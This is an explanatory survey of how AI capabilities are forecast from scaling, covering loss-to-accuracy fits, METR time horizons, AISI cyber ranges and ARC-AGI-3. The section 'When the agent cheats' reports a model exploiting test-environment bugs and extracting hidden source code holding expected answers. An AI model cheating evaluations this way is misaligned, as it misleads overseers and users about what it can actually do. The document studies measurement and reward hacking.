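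A laboratory could train many copies of its smaller models and extrapolate the share that learn the skill. This should work better than extending a line through single runs, provided that some of the small models succeed. If none of ten copies learns the skill, the true chance that a model of that size learns it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models, because the language models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were simple. In both the Pythia and Qwen experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck probably matters little for skills that are easy for a model of a given size. It should matter most for skills the model can barely learn, which are also the ones forecasters most want to know about.

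Developers can also make up for some bad luck after the main training run. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and others in which additional training on a specific task brought out abilities in models smaller than those that usually show them.

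## Forecasting GPT-4 and its successors from smaller models

A laboratory that trains its largest model only once wants to know beforehand what that model will be able to do. The best-known attempt to predict this from smaller models is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and its success rate on some programming problems, and both forecasts were close.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

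GPT-4 was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It used the same methods to train small models, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor term to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the final loss, using no partial results from the run. It measured loss on internal code excluded from the training data. On the published graph, GPT-4's loss falls almost exactly on the curve. The graph shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

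The forecast of ability used HumanEval, a set of small programming problems in Python. A model passes a problem if its program works, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that do. OpenAI found that the pass rates of small models roughly followed

−(average of log pass rate) = α/C^k

where C is the compute and α and k are constants. This is the exact-match formula from three-digit addition in another form, with a power law in compute in place of n·L. OpenAI fitted it to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training finished.

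OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well small models did on them. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The fit uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes the problems that small models cannot solve at all, which are the ones where a new ability would appear.

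The average logarithm of a model's pass rates also doesn't determine its test score. A model that passes one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent of the time has an average pass rate of 50 per cent. A model that passes both 30 per cent of the time has the same average logarithm, but an average pass rate of only 30 per cent. The report gives GPT-4's overall HumanEval score as 67 per cent, but no forecast of it.

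The report also gives no forecasts for the exams that GPT-4 took, and nobody could have predicted the pattern of results from a forecast of the loss on program code. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 per cent. On the AMC 12, an American school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 60 points out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 30. On the AMC 10, the version for younger students, GPT-4 scored 30, lower than GPT-3.5's 36.

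OpenAI discussed one trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether someone was right to accept a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went against those odds. Larger models had tended to do worse on this task than smaller ones, so a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

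### From compute to loss to test score

Meta's researchers tried to forecast a complete benchmark score, as they describe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They wanted to know how Llama 3's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, would do on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They worked in two steps:

1. They trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, measured their loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions, and fitted a line relating this loss to compute.
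2. They fitted an S-curve that converts the loss into accuracy. For this step they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones.

The method first predicts the large model's loss on the correct answers, then converts that loss into a score. The large model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small model. The forecast was slightly below the large model's actual score.

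The first step can go wrong because a small error in the slope of the line grows with the distance extrapolated. How much this matters depends on where the model falls on the S-curve. Suppose that accuracy on four-option questions rises from 25 to 100 per cent as the loss falls, with the midpoint at 0.6 nats, and that the first step may be wrong by 0.05 nats either way. With an invented but fairly steep curve, the forecasts are:

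| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Range if the loss is off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 25–26% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 45–80% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.5–99.9% |

The forecast is least certain in the middle, where the ability is appearing.

The second step is difficult if every small model is still guessing, because their scores don't indicate where the S-curve begins to rise. Llama 2 supplied points further up the curve, but Meta had trained it on different data and with a different way of splitting text into tokens, so the method assumes that the same loss means the same accuracy in both families. It also requires earlier models that can already do the task. ARC Challenge met this condition, since GPT-4 had scored 96 per cent on it the year before, but the method can't forecast an ability that no model yet has.

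### Probability on the wrong options

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced an additional difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so accuracy depends partly on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer does not measure.

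Take a question with three options, and suppose that a larger model gives the right one more probability than a smaller model did:

| | Right option | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Loss on right option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 nats | Right |
| Larger model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 nats | Wrong |

The larger model gives little probability to one wrong option but rates the other as more likely than the right answer. On a test made up entirely of such questions, the loss on the right answers would fall by 13 per cent while accuracy dropped from 100 per cent to zero. The Brier score would not help either. Although it is continuous, it gets slightly worse, rising from 0.54 to 0.56.

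Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores correlated with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That fell to 40 per cent when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

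Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. To forecast accuracy, one would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Right and wrong options tended to gain probability together, as in Wei and colleagues' tests, which gives some regularity that forecasters can use. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

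Meta's forecast came close on the same benchmark, so a good forecast of the total is possible despite the problem. An S-curve fitted to real models already includes the typical effect of the wrong options. It will mislead if a new model spreads its probability differently from the models in the fit.

### Signals below the threshold

When a test allows free-form answers, such as programs, forecasters can look for rare successes in models that appear to fail. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem repeatedly until it has passed once or twice, and dividing passes by attempts gives an estimate of its success rate. The researchers stopped at about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

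For the success rate P, they then assumed much the same formula as OpenAI, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

P = exp(−c/N^a)

where c and a are constants. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with 400 million succeeds once in 100. These two points give an exponent a of 0.5, and the formula supplies the rest:

| Parameters | Chance of success per attempt |
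|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01% (measured) |
| 400 million | 1% (measured) |
| 1.6 billion | 10% (predicted) |
| 6.4 billion | 32% (predicted) |
| 25.6 billion | 56% (predicted) |

The estimate for the smallest model need not be very precise. If the true rate were twice as high, at 0.02 per cent, the forecast for the largest model would drop only from 56 to 48 per cent. The forecast depends much more on whether the formula still holds at larger sizes.

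Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest one's HumanEval score from the others, with a deviation of 0.05 per cent. They were not extrapolating far, since the series included a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the largest took less than three times as much compute. On some other tasks, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence, so forecasts based on the formula would have been too low for the larger models.

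PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time. It also needs a quick way to check answers. Making 100,000 attempts is practical for short programs but not for a week-long research project.

Snell and colleagues (2024) based their forecasts on fine-tuning, additional training on a task that can bring out abilities in smaller models. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and measured how far this moved the jump in performance. They then extrapolated to no fine-tuning data to estimate where the jump would come without it. In some cases they could tell whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

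This method works on multiple-choice tests because it changes the model rather than the measurement. It requires plenty of examples, and the result depends on how an ability learned from examples relates to one learned from ordinary text. For a safety test, the fine-tuned score may be useful in itself, since anyone with a model's weights could fine-tune it in the same way.

### How many tasks scale predictably

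Each of these forecasts covered one or a few tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46, using results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. It checked whether a simple formula could relate the score on each task to the loss on general text. The formula fitted closely for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

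They also found that which training data look best can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, both large collections of mostly web text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss when it was measured on program code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed the order of the two groups.

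The experimental setup also affected whether a trend appeared. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve for another group, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre and colleagues' results showed a trend, but the second group's did not because its models covered a narrower range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks may therefore be ones for which the models were too small or too similar. Lourie and colleagues present their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods could change.

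### Fitting the score directly to compute

In December 2025, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has almost the same form, but it averages the logarithms of the pass rates, while theirs takes the logarithm of the average score.

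Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture of web text, mathematics and code, using 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted twelve benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest average error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they predicted the loss first and then the score, the errors were about three times as large. They attribute this to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies.

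Unlike Meta's, however, their two-step version did not use older, larger models to fit the upper part of the S-curve. The comparison therefore favours the direct method when only small models are available, but it doesn't show that Meta would have predicted more accurately without using the loss.

The direct method can also predict how an ability will improve after it appears, but not when it will appear, which is the hardest part of the problem. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, because such scores were too noisy. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task.

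A second experiment used similar models trained on C4 alone. The formula still worked on eight of the twelve benchmarks, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. Compute predicts a score only for a given mixture of data, so a forecast based on compute alone would have greatly overestimated these models' ability to program.

### Better proxies and smaller experiments

Two papers from 2026 try to make small experiments more informative. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replaced loss on general text with proxy measures taken on expert solutions. They gave a model the worked solution to a hard problem and recorded, at each token, measures such as how high the model ranked the expert's next token and how uncertain it was. They averaged these measures with extra weight on some tokens, such as rare ones.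 This addresses the problem with ordinary loss, in which the few tokens that need a particular skill hardly affect the average.

They tested the method on 18 models from six families, using six benchmarks that included olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They chose the best combination of measures on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. These rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on web text. They also report that similar measures roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute.

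Predicting a ranking is easier than predicting a score, and Patel and colleagues needed benchmark results for some of the models to choose their measures. The method also assumes that solutions are available. In the ranking experiment, other AI models wrote them, so existing systems could at least attempt the tasks. A model may also rate each step of a proof as likely when it sees the previous steps, yet be unable to find the proof by itself.

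The other paper is about the first step, from compute to loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the frequent unreliability of scaling laws fitted to very small models mostly to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far each step changes the weights. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

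This makes forecasts of loss from small models more credible, but *Small-Scale Experiments* does not forecast test scores. It relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. If this holds, a researcher can tell which of two designs will be more capable without knowing what either will be able to do. The finding can hold only on average, since Zhao and colleagues found that runs with almost the same training loss could differ in a skill because of the random seed.

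### Data, tasks and distance

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss is a good guide among models trained on the same data. Loss ranked Patel and colleagues' 18 models so badly because it is a poor guide across model families.

Fixed data cannot explain all of the difference, because Lourie and colleagues found irregular curves on most tasks even when they held the training and validation text constant. The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the rest. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and fitted only the runs that were clearly above chance. Lourie and colleagues' 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, where many scores had stayed at chance and then jumped.

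The forecasts also covered very different distances:

| Forecast | What it predicted | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | Loss on internal code | At least 10,000 times |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | Average log pass rate, without the 15 hardest problems | At least 1,000 times |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Accuracy on ARC Challenge | 3,800 times |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in training | 18 times |
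| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times |
| Snell and colleagues | Whether an ability has appeared | Up to 4 times |
| Hu and colleagues | Pass rate on HumanEval | Under 3 times |

The longest-range forecasts of ability come from companies that published one or two successful examples, and outsiders don't know how many others they tried. The academic studies and Apple's study report more of their results but extrapolate less far. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning is the only method in the table designed to predict when an ability will rise above chance. It extended to four times the compute and worked only in some cases.

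Developers also rarely keep conditions as constant as these experiments did. They change the data from one model to the next, and after pretraining they train models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to pretrained models, and warn that later training can change benchmark scores in ways the formula does not cover.

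## Long tasks: cyber ranges and time horizons

The forecasts for GPT-4 and its successors mostly concerned short answers, such as a multiple-choice option or a program of a few lines. People now also give AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) work that would take a person hours or days. An agent can be right at almost every step of such a task and still fail to finish it. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

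### Thirty-two steps in a row

Suppose a task has 32 steps, and an agent must get each one right before it can start the next. If its chance of getting a step right is always p, its chance of finishing the task is p^32. This is the exact-match formula for long sums, with steps in place of tokens.

| Chance of success per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 9 |
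| 0.95 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27 |

From the top row to the bottom, the success rate per step rises by a tenth, the average number of steps triples, and the chance of finishing rises about twentyfold.

The formula also gives the length of task that an agent finishes half the time, ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at a per-step success rate of 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999, but the same improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test. Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a long but simple task, along with the plan and all the facts it required, so the models only had to carry it out. Larger models stayed correct for more steps, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes on a single step.

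However, the success rate per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the model larger did not fix this, but training it to reason before answering largely did. For models with this problem, a forecast based on first-step accuracy would be too optimistic.

### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's computer network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

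The simple formula can be checked against these scores by finding the success rate per step that would produce each average:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Implied success per step | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Predicted chance of finishing | 22% | 46% |
| Attempts finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In both cases, the formula predicts more finished attempts than AISI saw, though ten attempts are too few to rule the formula out. A model with a 22 per cent chance of finishing each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 9 per cent of the time.

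The doubtful assumption is that all steps are equally hard. An agent that always completed the first 16 steps and never got past the 17th would also average 16, but it could never finish. The Mythos Preview results suggest something in between. Its three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each. If all steps were equally hard, the failed attempts should have ended after about 13. Some later steps are probably much harder than the early ones, in which case getting better at one or two of them could matter more than a small improvement on every step.

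An agent can also retry a failed step, which the formula does not account for. If half of all tries succeed, allowing three tries per step gives a 1 per cent chance of completing all 32 steps, five gives 36 per cent and seven gives 78 per cent. This may be one reason why scores kept improving as AISI let the models use more tokens, up to its limit of 100 million per attempt. Retrying carried little risk because the simulated network had no active defenders and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

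In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, they would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, which no model had completed before, so the improvement was probably real.

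### METR's time horizon

A single range shows how models do on one task. To compare models over several years, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long a skilled human takes, and the agent itself is typically several times faster when it succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

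1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task.
4. It fits an S-curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

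The curve has the form

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls with length.

By this measure, GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 tasks of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The horizon doubled every six or seven months over the whole period. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

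The time horizon improves on an ordinary test score because it has no fixed maximum and people can understand its unit, but it is still an average over a particular set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new figures differed somewhat but generally stayed within the old margins of error.

### Does every minute carry the same risk?

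In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50 per cent horizon:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

The success rate is then 80 per cent when t/h is 0.32, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon.

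For Claude Opus 4.5 it was much less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. The table compares Ord's formula with an S-curve drawn through both estimates:

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the S-curve |
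|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The model did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and the fitted curve implies that it would do better on long ones. The S-curve and Ord's curve have different shapes, so they would differ somewhat even if he were right, and errors in the human times would flatten the S-curve further. But the most likely reason for such a large gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

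Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a 50 per cent horizon of 20 hours on the easier kind and one hour on the harder. On an equal mixture of the two, it would succeed half the time on tasks of 3 hours 14 minutes and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 41 minutes. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.21, although Ord's model holds exactly for each kind of task separately.

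METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third and always failed on another third. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, six runs should all succeed or all fail on only 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but on many individual tasks it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. A user who knows which tasks it nearly always completes can rely on it for those far more than the average suggests.

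AISI's two kinds of cyber test also show that how long a task takes a person is an incomplete measure of its difficulty. Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts at a 20-hour range. If its failure rate were constant, it would succeed on 74 to 82 per cent of tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. In AISI's collection of shorter, self-contained tasks, it completed all six tasks of that length on every attempt, with a fortieth as many tokens. The estimates of human time may be wrong, but working across a whole network is probably also harder than solving an isolated problem that takes a person equally long.

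### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its suite had few tasks long enough for Claude Opus 4.6, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is 15 months of progress at one doubling every 4.2 months. The lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the jump between the two models could have been much smaller than it looked. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

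In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. She based this on the long-run trend and allowed for some acceleration. By March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her prediction was much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few long tasks and the human completion times for them are more often guesses.

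In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had the same difficulty. In February it had estimated that the 80 per cent horizon on its self-contained cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but they succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could not tell how far their horizons extended. It could produce an estimate only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It was unclear whether progress had accelerated permanently, and AISI could not determine this with tasks that took at most 12 hours.

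Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. Success is also harder to define in work that lasts for weeks, because the goal may change and people may disagree about the result.

METR extended its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations,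 and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they are closer to a researcher's work than writing a program that either passes its tests or fails.

### When the agent cheats

When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts (METR, 2026, in a summary OpenAI reviewed before publication).

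There are at least three ways to score such attempts. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts as success | 70% |
| Attempts left out | 57% |
| Counts as failure | 40% |

Each choice changes how far this model's success rate is above or below 50 per cent, and so gives a different horizon. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does what the user asked, but may underestimate what it could do, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it could not cheat. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids guessing, but biases the sample if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. Reward hacking of this kind can make a proxy unreliable even when its tasks are long enough. METR adds that the instructions in the harness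 can affect how often a model cheats.

### From benchmark to workplace

A horizon measured on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace many workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program scores every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

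METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's daily work. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, because someone who already knows a project would often be faster. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks parts of it. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. These warnings contradict the claim that METR presents its tasks as typical, but they also support Witkin's objection to using the graph to predict when AI will automate jobs.

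In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At 80 per cent success, he estimates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, he puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

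Naam got both benchmark figures by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons, so neither is a METR measurement. The 26.7-hour figure is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable. His comparison is therefore strongest as a criticism of people who extend METR's trend and treat the result as a forecast of real work. He credits METR with recognising the gap and trying to close it.

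OpenAI's own reports allow a rough check. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes no success rate. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives rates for shorter tasks. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), Infobae's article on the follow-up, reports that agents succeeded on 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent.

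One can draw METR's kind of S-curve through the two rates for each month, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and it fits his claim that the internal 80 per cent horizon is growing much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's graph predict. The 50 per cent horizon, however, is growing at close to METR's trend. OpenAI's agents seem to have improved quickly on long tasks while still failing many short ones. METR has found similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent on its own tasks, so the difference here may come from the kind of work. But the 80 per cent estimates are weaker than the 50 per cent ones, because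 they assume the curve keeps the same shape for tasks far shorter than two hours.

The two sets of tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the models. METR times most of its tasks by having people complete them, while a researcher may give an agent a task that turns out to be impossible. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Without help, OpenAI's agents handled 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. A change in the mix of tasks could move the overall rate even if the agents stayed the same, and OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

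## ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch index: sudden scores on a steady trend

Between March and September 2026, the best score by a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, rose from 0.37 to 62.7 per cent. Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, kept rising at 14 to 16 points a year, as it had since late 2024.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
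|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 154.6 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to the leading models released up to June. The line predicted 165.3 for the day of Astra's release, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra was close to the trend. Yet ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the games, described the model as a "noticeable step-function change" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both descriptions can be right if scores on a single test follow an S-curve as the index rises.

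### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents the games as a test of how well an agent explores and plans in an unfamiliar environment. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people solved every game.

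A model must also solve the games efficiently. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 per cent.

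Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels weighted from 1 to 6, a model that solves only the first level, using three times as many actions as the human, scores a ninth of 1/21, or 0.5 per cent. The launch scores could therefore hide some progress, much as exact match hid small models' progress in arithmetic. The squaring also makes the later rise steeper, because a model that halves its actions quadruples its score.

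ARC Prize found that once a frontier model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A model's score on a single game is therefore likely to be either very low or fairly high. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize published two sets of scores for Astra on the same day. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for Astra.

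| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

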